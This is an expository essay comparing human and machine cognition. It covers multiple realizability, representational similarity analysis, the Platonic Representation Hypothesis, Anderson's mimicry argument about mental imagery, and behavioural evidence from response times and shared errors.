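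Men with very different cones hardly disagree about colours. In a standard test, a person adjusts a light until it looks pure yellow, with no trace of red or green. Jay Neitz and colleagues (2002), in *Color Perception Is Mediated by a Plastic Neural Mechanism that Is Adjustable in Adults*, reported that people choose very similar wavelengths despite large differences in their cones. They also had people spend hours a day in coloured light or wearing coloured filters. Over several days their choice of pure yellow shifted, and the shift persisted for some time after they went back to ordinary light. The visual system apparently adjusts the balance between the cone signals to suit the light it usually receives.

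Both cases are strong evidence that different mechanisms can give the same result, but weaker evidence that different processes can. The simulated lobster circuits all had the same three kinds of cell connected in the same pattern, so one could describe them as a single process with different settings. The eyes may give the same result because they share a process that corrects for whatever cones a person has. The two ways of finding ships are a clearer example of judging alike by different steps, though Pylyshyn was describing possible designs and didn't compare two finished programs.

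### The problem of grain

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) object that Putnam's argument describes mental states more coarsely than brain states. Philosophers who say that a person and an octopus can both be hungry treat hunger as something that makes an animal look for food, but they describe the two brains in fine detail when they say that the brains are in different states. This mismatch makes multiple realizability look inevitable. Human and octopus hunger also differ a lot in detail, and at a fine enough grain no two human brains are ever in the same state. Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists work at a coarser grain, identifying corresponding brain areas across individuals and species and using what they learn about one to understand another.

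In *The Multiple Realization Book*, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro (2016) argue that not every physical difference counts as multiple realization. Shapiro had earlier used corkscrews to make the point. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull out a cork in the same way, so the metal is irrelevant. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with two wings are better candidates, because their parts pull out the cork in different ways. By this standard, multiple realization is less common than Putnam's followers assumed.

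The objection works against anyone who changes the level of detail partway through an argument. Differences of process can still be real, because one can choose a level of detail and compare both systems at it. The right level depends on what one wants to know. Someone trying to predict which ships a program will miss needs to know whether it relies on signatures or on knowledge of harbours, but not how it multiplies numbers.

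Comparing two processes at the wrong level of detail makes the comparison trivial. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, apply Pylyshyn's standard to Centaur and conclude that it uses one procedure, predicting the next piece of text, in all 160 experiments. But at a similar level of detail, the human volunteers also used one procedure throughout, taking in what the experimenter showed them and responding.

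In *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, Egan attributes a more radical argument to John Searle and the later Putnam: every physical system implements every computation, so saying which one a brain carries out explains nothing. A brick wall, for example, goes through countless tiny physical changes, and somebody could label four of them with the intermediate results of a sum. The natural reply is that the wall would have gone through the same changes if the sum had been different. An algorithm also specifies what would happen with other inputs, which labels attached afterwards don't do.

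### Whether two processes can be entirely different

For some tasks, people can't be quite right when they say that a machine reaches the same judgements as a person by an "entirely different" process. Suppose a museum gives tours to groups of exactly four, and an attendant must be able to say at any moment whether the visitors so far divide evenly into groups. One attendant counts the visitors and divides the total by four. Another moves a peg around a board with four holes, advancing it one hole for each visitor.

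The correct answer is no after one visitor and still no after two, but a system that takes the visitors one at a time and always answers correctly must distinguish these situations. If two more people arrive, the totals are three and four, and the answers are no and yes. A system that was in the same state after one visitor as after two would also be in the same state after three as after four, and would get one of them wrong. By the same reasoning, a system that is always right must distinguish four situations: nobody left over, one, two or three. The attendant who counts distinguishes many more, but anyone who knows the count can work out where the peg is.

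John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a general version of this in the 1950s. Suppose two sequences of inputs would require different answers if the same further inputs were added to both. A system that always answers correctly must then be in a different state after one sequence than after the other. A conversation is also a sequence of inputs, so any remark that should affect a later reply must leave some trace in every system that replies properly.

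Two systems can both meet this requirement and still may share little of their process. Block's machine meets it by storing the whole conversation so far, and that doesn't make it think like Aunt Bertha. The theorem specifies which situations a system must tell apart, but not how. It also applies only when the inputs arrive in order. Someone with a photograph of all the visitors could cross them off in fours, starting anywhere, without going through the states of the peg. Two systems that agree only on most cases, as people and machines usually do, can differ more in their processes than two that are always right. Processes that produce the same judgements can therefore often be called "very different", though "entirely different" is too strong for many tasks.

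### A middle grade of equivalence

Richardson and colleagues want a standard between matching outputs and matching algorithms, and they propose their looser sense of "strong" equivalence for this. They set Pylyshyn's standard aside because a transformer trained on text is unlikely to use the same algorithm as a brain and has no need to. In their sense, two systems are strongly equivalent to the extent that they show the same seven features:

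- making attempts and revising them
- returning to a problem over time
- tolerating uncertainty
- responding to the material
- deciding what is worth pursuing
- answering to other people
- changing as a result of the work

Richardson and colleagues propose tests that researchers could use to score people and machines on the same tasks without knowing the algorithm of either. One test would set a problem that is worded as if it had a single answer but lacks the information needed to determine one. The scorer would record whether the person or machine notices the gap and considers other ways to frame the problem. Two solvers who give the same answer could get different scores, and one with a worse answer could score higher. Richardson and colleagues haven't yet collected data with these tests.

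Their reason for setting Pylyshyn's standard aside is less convincing. A machine doesn't need to use a human algorithm, so engineers have good reason not to make that a goal. But the standard still matters when the question is whether the machine and the human reason alike, because the answer may simply be no. A difference in material doesn't rule out a match either, as Simon's two computers show.

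It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a feature or only appears to. Richardson and colleagues count a return to an earlier problem only if the solver itself carries the earlier work forward. An AI system that rereads its own notes doesn't qualify, so they would remove its stored record before testing it. But a scientist might also do badly on that test without her notebooks.

The middle grade leaves out the steps. The two museum attendants never revise an attempt or reframe the problem, so we can't use the seven features to tell counting from moving a peg. The same is true of the two programs that look for ships, if each runs once and marks the photograph.

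## The view that systems which judge alike come to share an internal structure

Two systems that tell the same situations apart can still differ in which ones they represent as similar. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that capable systems come to agree on this too. On this view, any network that sorts photographs well will end up with similar internal states for dogs and wolves and very different ones for cars, whatever its size and starting weights, because dogs really are more like wolves than like cars. Wide agreement in judgement would then be evidence of a shared internal structure.

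Testing this view requires comparing the internal states of systems that may have no parts in common, and philosophers argued for years about whether this is possible.

### Fodor and Lepore's challenge

If a layer of a network has three units, its activation for any input is a list of three numbers, which one can plot as a point in three-dimensional space. Paul Churchland built a theory of concepts on this idea. He thinks that concepts are points, regions or paths in the space of a brain's possible activity, and that two concepts are similar when they lie close together. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) contrasts this with the theory that concepts are wordlike elements of an inner language.

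Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that a concept's position means something only relative to a set of axes. Each unit in a network is one axis, so networks of different sizes have different numbers of axes, and even networks of the same size have different axes if their units respond to different things. To say that your concept of a dog and mine are in the same place, we must first know that your axes stand for the same properties as mine. But the theory was supposed to explain whether two minds represent the same property.

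Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing networks by the distances between their states, which removes the need to match their axes. If one map of a country is printed at twice the size of another and turned sideways, the coordinates of every town differ, but towns that are far apart on one map are also far apart on the other.

### Comparing distances step by step

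Neuroscientists call a later version of the method *representational similarity analysis*. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it because they had no obvious way to match the units of a computer model with what researchers measure in brains, such as the firing of single cells or the activity of small blocks of tissue in a scan.

In this invented example, system A has one unit and system B has two. Each row of the table gives their activity for one of three pictures.

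| Picture | A's unit | B's first unit | B's second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The next step is to measure how far apart the pictures are within each system, which can be done simply by adding up the differences across its units. In A, the dog is 1 from the wolf and 4 from the car, and the wolf is 5 from the car. In B, the dog is 1 + 1 = 2 from the wolf and 2 + 6 = 8 from the car, and the wolf is 3 + 7 = 10 from the car.

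The last step is to correlate the two lists of distances, 1, 4, 5 and 2, 8, 10. A correlation of 1 means that the lists rise exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Here the correlation is 1, because every distance in B is twice the distance in A. Yet neither of B's units behaves like A's. From wolf to dog to car, A's unit goes up by 1 and then by 4, while one of B's units goes up by 1 and then by 2, and the other by 1 and then by 6.

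Three pictures are far too few for a real study. A system with distances of 1, 5 and 5 would still have a correlation of 0.97 with A, and so would almost any system that put the two animals close together and the car far away. A hundred pictures give 4,950 pairs, which makes a high correlation much harder to get by chance.

### Networks that name colours

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that learned to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a list of light intensities at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in several ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. One group of networks received the intensities as decimals, another in binary, and a third as bumps of activity, each spread over five units. A fourth group received only a serial number for each sample. Each network had three units in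 its middle layer.

The middle layers of networks that received the same kind of input correlated above 0.87, although each network started from different random weights. Across the decimal, binary and bump versions, the correlations were all above 0.8. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the middle layer from three to ten units and found an average correlation of 0.934 among networks with the decimal input. The middle layers correlated only about 0.23 with the input, so the networks hadn't just copied its arrangement.

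This is good evidence that size and starting weights don't matter much, but weaker evidence about species with different senses. Before any learning, the decimal and bump inputs already correlated almost perfectly, and the binary input correlated about 0.6 with both. Only the serial numbers were really different. In the second experiment, networks given serial numbers and networks given decimals correlated only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason, and they may be right, but this comparison mattered most for their claim.

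The task also accounts for some of the agreement. A network can't label five colours correctly unless its middle layer separates them, so any two successful networks will place reds near other reds and away from blues. A more informative test is whether they also share structure that the labels don't require, such as placing purple closer to blue than to yellow.

### What the distances leave out

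Churchland took these results as a decisive answer to the challenge. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied that he had answered a different question. An axis in a space of brain activity represents one neuron's activity, whereas an axis in a space of meanings represents a property, such as how heavy or how alive something is. Laakso and Cottrell had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states, but not how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts.

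Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles, while the other has no notion of being alive. They agree about every property they both recognise, but it seems wrong to say they have the same concept of a rock.

Laakso and Cottrell's method can handle part of this. If someone thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles, their state for rocks would presumably be closer to their states for animals than it is in other people, so the distances would differ. But the distances wouldn't show that the disagreement was about life rather than, say, temperature. Fodor and Lepore also point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter a great deal which respect that is. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it is much like the same landscape without one. A system could match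 a person on nearly every distance between landscapes and still fail to distinguish those with a tiger from those without, which is the distinction the person most needs.

A similar problem arises with the wolf, the dog and the car. Suppose A responds to the shape of the object in each picture and B responds only to the background. If the wolf stands in a forest, the dog in a park and the car in a street, B's distances could still be 2, 8 and 10, because a forest looks more like a park than like a street. The correlation would then still be 1, even though B has no information about animals. A photograph of the dog in the street would expose the difference, because A would keep the dog near the wolf and B would move it closer to the car. But a standard set may contain very few such photographs.

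Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakes of this kind could explain why studies comparing primate vision with image networks have contradicted one another. In their simulations, two systems that provably relied on different properties of the pictures could still get a high similarity score, because those properties occurred together in the test pictures. They call this a mimic effect. They also found that the score for the same two systems could change with the test pictures, so researchers shouldn't report it as a fact about the systems alone.

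The scores can also mislead when a system uses several properties. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares many small networks, each trained to output two properties of its input. The scores gave a heavily distorted picture of which networks had the same tasks, because some properties take up more of a network's activity than others. Suppose that a difference in an easy property moves the network's internal state by 10 and a difference in a hard one moves it by 1. Two inputs that differ in both are then about 10.05 apart (the square root of 10² + 1²), so the hard property has almost no effect on the distance. Networks that share only the easy property will look nearly identical, even though each also computes a different hard property correctly.

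### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different designs, training data and purposes are converging on one way of representing the world, and that it reflects the statistics of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

Huh and colleagues' most surprising evidence comes from comparing networks that have learned only from pictures with networks that have learned only from text. They gave the picture networks a set of images and the language models the matching captions. For each item, they listed the items that each network had placed closest to it and counted how many appeared on both lists. If the three closest items to a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one network and a wolf, a cat and a cow in the other, the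 overlap is two out of three. The overlap grew as the models became larger and better.

Agreement between the networks grew to only about 0.16, however, where 1 would be perfect. That is far above chance, since two unrelated networks would share around 1% of the ten neighbours compared for each of about a thousand items. But more than eight in ten neighbours still differed, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether these differences are mostly noise or something real that nobody has explained yet.

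Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve just one. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

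They also describe what the networks might be converging on. In a simplified model of the world, a network arranges events by how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. For two events *a* and *b*, the measure is

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ].

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leads in 5%, we would expect both in 0.5% of scenes by chance. If both actually appear in 4%, the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text could reach the same figure if both kinds of data accurately reflected the scenes, but that condition seems hard to meet. Most sheep are white, but people seldom write "white sheep", so a language model may learn a very different figure for how often the two go together.

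*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks often arrange things alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues say that representations converge on the probabilities of events in the world, and the paper objects that they can't, because a set of probabilities isn't a representation. This objection seems partly about wording, since Huh and colleagues do specify how a network could encode those probabilities. The problem with the sheep is harder to answer. It is also unclear how far Huh and colleagues' formula describes real networks, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on what networks are converging to.

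### Whether the convergence is real

The strongest criticism of the evidence comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026), which found that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity even when they haven't become more alike.

Larger networks can appear more alike by chance, partly because they have more units that could match accidentally. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the larger pair has many more chances to produce a high score by accident.

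Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling which items were paired across the two networks, so that one network's state for a dog might be compared with the other's state for a teapot, and then recalculating the score. They repeated this many times to find how high the score gets by chance, and counted only the excess over that level as agreement.

After this correction, most of the growth with network size disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, such as centred kernel alignment, but neighbour overlap kept growing. Larger networks therefore seem to agree more about which things are closest to a dog, for example, without a similar increase in agreement about how close those things are. One network might place a wolf, a fox and a cat at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a dog, while another places them in the same order at distances 1, 1.1 and 9.

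Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian view, but others have questioned it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, so whole arrangements may be converging after all. They also point out that Huh and colleagues claimed a very demanding kind of agreement but based it on neighbour overlap, which is much easier to satisfy. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in how much of the arrangement they cover. The division between measures of nearby items and measures of the whole arrangement may therefore not be the right one.

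There is good evidence so far that larger networks share more of their neighbours, but the evidence for any stronger claim is unclear. The finding is still substantial, because language models and image networks are not trained to match each other.

Sharing an internal structure doesn't settle what the shared states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs for dogs and also for wolves on a dark night, it could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "dog or wolf in the dark" and always be right. Correlations between states and pictures fit both descriptions equally well. The same problem arises when animals and green backgrounds appear together, because the state could represent either one. The paper recommends looking at what a system uses the state to do. This seems sensible, because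 a guard dog's owner and a shepherd have different reasons to care about mistaking a wolf for a dog.

### Comparing machines with people

Agreement among networks might be weak evidence about people, since most networks learn by similar methods and often from overlapping data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore extends the Platonic hypothesis to the brain. If size and better training push models towards an ideal representation that brains share, they should also make models match brain activity more closely. The paper reviews brain-imaging studies and finds support for this prediction. But larger models can also match brain activity more closely because they represent more of the properties of a sentence that affect the brain, without organizing them as a brain does.

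Researchers can also start from people's judgements of similarity. In a common task, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out, such as the car when the others are a dog and a wolf. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) gave this task to language models, including one that also accepts pictures, and collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. They then used a program to give each object 66 numbers, so that objects the models tended to keep together had similar numbers.

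Many of these 66 dimensions had an obvious meaning, and the objects fell into groups much like those that people's choices produce. The dimensions also predicted activity in parts of the human brain that respond strongly to faces, bodies and places. The 1,854 objects can form more than a billion sets of three. The models answered fewer than half a percent of these, but the program still did well at predicting choices it hadn't been given.

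But Du and colleagues calculated the dimensions from the models' answers, not from their activations. That 66 dimensions predict a model's choices doesn't show that the model has 66 matching internal states. The study is strong evidence that the models judge similarity much as people do, but only indirect evidence about how they do it.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) compared people with VGG-16, an image classifier. They took the network's activations for three pictures at a time, treated the two most similar as a pair and counted the third as its odd one out. They then used the same method to work out the dimensions behind the network's choices and people's. The network's dimensions included kinds of object as well as colours, textures and shapes, but visual properties dominated, while people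 relied much more on what the objects were. VGG-16 is an old design, and newer networks may be closer to people. Still, the study shows why a single similarity score is not enough, since a network can put a strawberry near a raspberry for their shared colour, while a person does so because both are fruit.

Language models also differ from people in how they represent the members of a category. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychological data and grouped them by the lists of numbers that language models use for the corresponding words. The groups matched human categories well above chance. But the numbers only weakly reflected how typical people judge each item to be of its category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues argue that models favour compact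 groups that take little information to describe, whereas human categories keep more detail and so are less compact.

Part of the gap may come from studying words outside sentences, because what counts as a typical bird depends on whether one is talking about gardens or Antarctica. Still, the finding fits badly with a simple account of convergence. Larger networks agree with one another about close neighbours, but Shani and colleagues found that models are least like people in the finer distinctions within a category. The computer scientists John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim go further and doubt that machine concepts will converge on human ones.

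All three comparisons use finished arrangements or final choices. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Jennifer Hu, Michael Lepori and Michael Franke, 2025) instead examines the processing that leads to an answer. Researchers can estimate which answer ranks highest after each layer of a transformer. When a model is asked for the capital of Illinois, for example, Chicago might rank highest in the earlier layers before Springfield overtakes it. People may also think of Chicago first, which could slow their response or make them move the computer mouse towards Chicago before they choose Springfield.

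Across five studies, which covered pictures as well as text, these changes from layer to layer helped predict how quickly and accurately people responded, even after Hu, Lepori and Franke accounted for the model's confidence in its final answer. Of the human comparisons, this is the most relevant to process because it concerns intermediate states. It suggests that similar things make a case hard for both models and people. But similar difficulty doesn't require similar steps, since longer numbers slow down both adding digits and carrying a remainder.

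### What a shared arrangement implies about the steps

The two museum attendants in the tours-of-four example show that systems can agree perfectly without sharing an arrangement of internal states. The attendant who counts has reached different numbers after one visitor and after five, while the other has the peg in the same hole both times. The distances between their states are therefore quite different, even though the two attendants always give the same answer.

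A believer in convergence could reply that the attendant who counts uses more states than the four needed. Myhill and Nerode's result also implies that the smallest system that always gets the answer right is unique, apart from the names of its states. If training pushes networks towards economical solutions, as Huh and colleagues suggest, networks with the same task might well end up with the same states. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the view, but it applies most clearly to exact tasks with inputs that arrive in order. It also doesn't determine the distances between states, since the four holes could be in a square or in a long row.

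Two systems can also share an arrangement but reach it by different steps. Suppose a network positions a thousand photographs by processing edges, shapes and so on, and someone copies the final positions into a look-up table. The distances between those photographs would be the same in the table and the network, so the correlation between the two sets of distances would be 1. As with 10,002 and the table of numbers divisible by 3, a new photograph would reveal the difference, because the look-up table would have no position for it.

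If two systems arrange the same items alike when compared at several stages, from beginning to end, fewer procedures fit both of them. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, treat it as an advantage that a table of distances ignores what individual neurons do, because those details vary from brain to brain without any difference in the computation. This is also a drawback for studying process, since some of the ignored details may concern how one state leads to the next.

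Fodor and Lepore give the example of a small brain in which a certain pattern of activity in a group of neurons makes the animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, were part of a much larger brain, the pattern could still occur, but it might no longer make the animal flee, because that depends on which other neurons the group is connected to. A researcher who compared only the patterns would count the two brains as alike. To find out whether the pattern still affects the animal's behaviour, the researcher would have to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes too.

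## What behaviour reveals about the process behind a judgement

Researchers can seldom change a pattern of activity in a living human brain and observe the effect, so psychologists have mostly had to ask questions and record people's answers, mistakes and response times. In the late 1970s, they disagreed about whether such evidence can ever show how a person reaches a judgement. Their argument also applies to many language models, because companies often keep the weights private and outsiders can only put questions to the model.

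### Anderson's argument

Psychologists disagreed about mental images. Some thought that people who picture their living room use an internal state that works like a picture. Others thought that they use *propositions*, abstract statements such as "the lamp is left of the sofa", which are true or false but belong to no particular language. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour can't show which view is right, because every theory of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that predicts the same behaviour.

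He started from a point that Pylyshyn had also made, that we can't derive predictions from a representation without specifying the processes that use it. Every experiment therefore tests the two together, and a theorist who changes the representation can keep the same predictions by changing the processes too.

Anderson's proof divides a theory into three kinds of process. *Encoding* turns a stimulus into an internal state, *transformation* turns one internal state into another, and *decoding* turns an internal state into a response. Take a machine that hears a number and says its double. Given thirty-seven, it stores 37, transforms that into 74 and says "seventy-four". A second machine stores XXXVII. It can translate XXXVII back into 37, double it and translate the result into LXXIV, which it then decodes as "seventy-four". If *T* is the first machine's transformation and *f* translates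 its states into the second machine's, the second machine's transformation is

*T*\* = *f* · *T* · *f*⁻¹,

read from right to left: translate back, transform, translate again. The second machine has one state for each state of the first, goes through them in the same order and always gives the same response.

This works only if the translation is one-to-one and a computation can reverse it, a condition Anderson calls preservation of internal distinctions. A machine that stores only whether a number is odd or even can't mimic the doubling machine, because no computation can recover 37 from "odd".

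Anderson argued that the mimic need not be slower than the original, even though it translates twice at every step. It might work faster, so that all three operations together take as long as the doubling alone took in the original. Knowledge of how the brain carries out each step could rule this out, but he thought nobody had it.

Anderson also thought the detour was seldom necessary. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard had shown people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Anderson's alternative model uses a list of statements about the letter's lines and its angle. It turns the letter upright by changing the angle in the list a little at a time, so it predicts the same pattern of times without containing a picture.

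Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had called this sort of account contrived, because a list of statements could turn a letter upside down in one step by swapping "left" with "right" and so on. Anderson answered that a computer program that stores a picture can also turn it by 180 degrees as easily as by one degree. Both theories need the extra assumption that the turning is gradual.

### The replies to Anderson

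*Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) argues that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusions. It criticizes, among other things, the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. Such a translation may not exist, because real theories often differ in what information they keep. A picture of a star above a plus has to put some distance between them, but the statement "the star is above the plus" doesn't mention distance. Someone who stored only the statement couldn't say later how far apart the two were.

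A defender of propositions could add the distance to the list, but Hayes-Roth denied that merely accounting for the same data earns a propositional model as much credit as an image model. Anderson had partly anticipated this objection. He pointed out that psychologists often felt that a result followed from images without deriving it. Where someone had derived a result, he thought the credit belonged to the representation and the processes together. This is fair, but it still gives the pair that made the prediction some credit that a pair assembled afterwards doesn't get.

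Pylyshyn also wrote a reply. He was unconvinced because he wanted a good model's times to follow from basic operations that stay the same from one task to the next. In the example with Roman numerals, suppose doubling takes the first machine 10 units of time and a harder operation takes it 100. If the mimic's two translations take 5 units each, it needs 20 and 110. It would have to run twice as fast to match the first time but only 1.1 times as fast to match the second. No single speed would match both unless the translations took almost no time. Picking a new speed for each operation would match the times without explaining them.

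Anderson's argument establishes that behaviour can't single out one representation from all the possible ones, though he didn't conclude that behaviour is useless. A wrong prediction still counts against a model and every model equivalent to it. If behaviour includes response times, mistakes and answers to new questions, then a difference between two systems is good evidence that their processes differ somewhere, but many different processes could produce the same behaviour.

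How strongly a match suggests a shared process also depends on how the match came about. Anderson's mimic fits because a theorist built it to fit. Two systems that nobody had adjusted to each other would be unlikely to agree by accident on response times, mistakes and new questions. Language models are harder to judge because their developers trained them to predict what people write. This makes them somewhat like mimics in their answers, but not in their timing, since ordinary text doesn't record how long its writers took to think.

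### Response times

Response times can rule out some explanations of how people reach a judgement. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes a classic experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer when the list was longer, which suggests that they were going through it in memory. If they had stopped on reaching the right digit, they would have answered faster for digits near the start of the list. They were no faster for those digits, so they apparently went through the whole list every time, even after finding the digit.

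The essay uses this result to argue against preferring the theory with the most efficient procedure when several fit the data. The brain evidently doesn't always use efficient procedures. But the result doesn't quite prove that people check one digit at a time. A person who checked all the digits at once with a fixed supply of effort would also slow down on a longer list, because each digit would get less effort. Anderson mentions whether a process is serial or parallel as another question that behaviour might be unable to settle.

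Timing can show that people reach the same judgement by different processes, and the best example is a task with sentences and pictures. In *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978) had 70 students read a sentence such as "plus is not above star" for as long as they liked. The students then pressed a key, saw a picture of a star and a plus, one above the other, and pressed another key for "true" or "false". The computer recorded the reading time and the checking time separately.

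According to a model that Patricia Carpenter and Marcel Just had proposed, people turn the picture into a statement and compare it with the sentence part by part. Whenever they find a mismatch they mark it and start again, so a sentence with more mismatches takes more comparisons. For a picture of a star above a plus, the model predicts these checking times, where *k* is the time for the simplest case:

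| Sentence | Correct answer | Predicted checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus | true | *k* |
| Plus is above star | false | *k* + 1 |
| Star is not above plus | false | *k* + 4 |
| Plus is not above star | true | *k* + 5 |

The model accounted for 89% of the variation in the average times across the four kinds of sentence, but the correlation between an individual student's times and the predictions ranged from nearly 1 to −0.88. MacLeod and colleagues therefore divided the students by how well the model fitted them. It fitted 43 well and 16 badly, and the other 11 fell in between. Among the 16 it fitted badly, the word "not" made no reliable difference to the checking time.

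MacLeod and colleagues suggested that these 16 had turned the sentence into a mental picture before pressing the first key. They then only had to check whether the real picture matched it, and the wording no longer mattered. If so, they should have spent longer reading and less time checking than the 43. They did, reading for 2.58 seconds on average and checking for 0.65, while the 43 read for 1.65 seconds and checked for 1.21. This is a fair test because the researchers grouped students by the pattern of their checking times, not the average length. An experimenter who measured only total time would have found 2.86 seconds for the 43 and 3.23 for the 16, and might have concluded only that some students were a little slower.

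Many of the students had also taken tests of verbal and spatial ability a couple of years earlier. The two groups had similar verbal scores, but the 16 had much higher spatial scores, averaging 60 compared with 49 for the 43. After MacLeod and colleagues allowed for the overlap between the two abilities, faster checking went with better verbal scores among the 43 and with better spatial scores among the 16.

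Mathews, Hunt and MacLeod (1980), in *Strategy Choice and Strategy Training in Sentence-Picture Verification*, repeated the experiment with 32 new students, of whom 11 seemed to use the pictorial strategy. The researchers then taught every student both strategies, one on each of the next two days. After training, the students' times looked almost exactly like those of people who had chosen the same strategy themselves. This is a valuable check because the training gave the researchers independent grounds for saying which process was at work. The grounds were not entirely independent, though, because the researchers told students using the pictorial strategy not to press the key until they had formed the image, which would lengthen the reading time anyway.

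Roberts, Wood and Gilmore (1994) discuss methodological and theoretical difficulties with this task in *The sentence—picture verification task*. Anderson's argument also still applies, because the 16 might have worked out a plain statement, "star on top", while reading and never formed an image. MacLeod and colleagues thought the link with spatial ability counted against a purely verbal explanation of this kind, but spatial ability may help with such statements too. The times are convincing evidence that the two groups did the work at different stages, but much weaker evidence of what form their intermediate states took.

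The experiments also complicate any comparison between machines and people, because anyone who says that a machine does or doesn't reason "like a person" may have to specify which person and on which day. A program built on Carpenter and Just's model would have matched the average student well but the 16 hardly at all.

Comparing the response times of people and machines is harder, because a computer's speed depends on its hardware and on how many other users it is serving. Some recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this text can be used in place of time. Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that, across seven kinds of reasoning problem, models wrote more before answering the questions that took people longer. The same problems therefore tend to require more effort from both. This rules out a process that takes equal effort for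 every problem, such as looking answers up in a table, but it is consistent with many others.

### Shared mistakes

Two systems that each get 80% of cases right may fail on the same cases or on different ones. Their rate of agreement is a poor way to tell which, because accurate systems often agree anyway. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will be right or wrong together on 68% by chance alone.

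A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two systems are each right on 80% of cases and their errors are independent, they will be right or wrong together on 68% of cases by chance. If they are actually right or wrong together on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. At 70%, kappa is only about 0.06. In a thousand cases, both systems would be wrong on 150 in the first example and 50 in the second, compared with 40 expected by chance.

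A kappa near zero makes it unlikely that the same weaknesses cause both systems' mistakes. A high kappa is harder to interpret, since some photographs are so blurred that almost any process would fail on them. Comparing the systems' wrong answers helps, because two systems that both call a blurred dog a "teapot" have more in common than two that give different wrong answers.

When Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied the statistic to image classifiers in 2020, they found that the networks made very similar mistakes to one another, as did people, but a network and a person agreed little more than chance would predict. Those networks are now outdated, but language models also make similar mistakes to one another. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that on one collection of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing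 at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models at grading, a task that has no answer key. The study used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people had already rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and 17 language models did the same.

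Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each group's ratings to estimate the quality of each summary, how strict each rater is, and how hard it is to score well on each of the four qualities. The model uses these estimates to predict every rating. They then measured how far the actual ratings were from the predictions. If the model predicts that three raters will give 4, 4 and 3, and they give 5, 3 and 3, the gaps are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. A large average suggests the raters found that item difficult or unclear.

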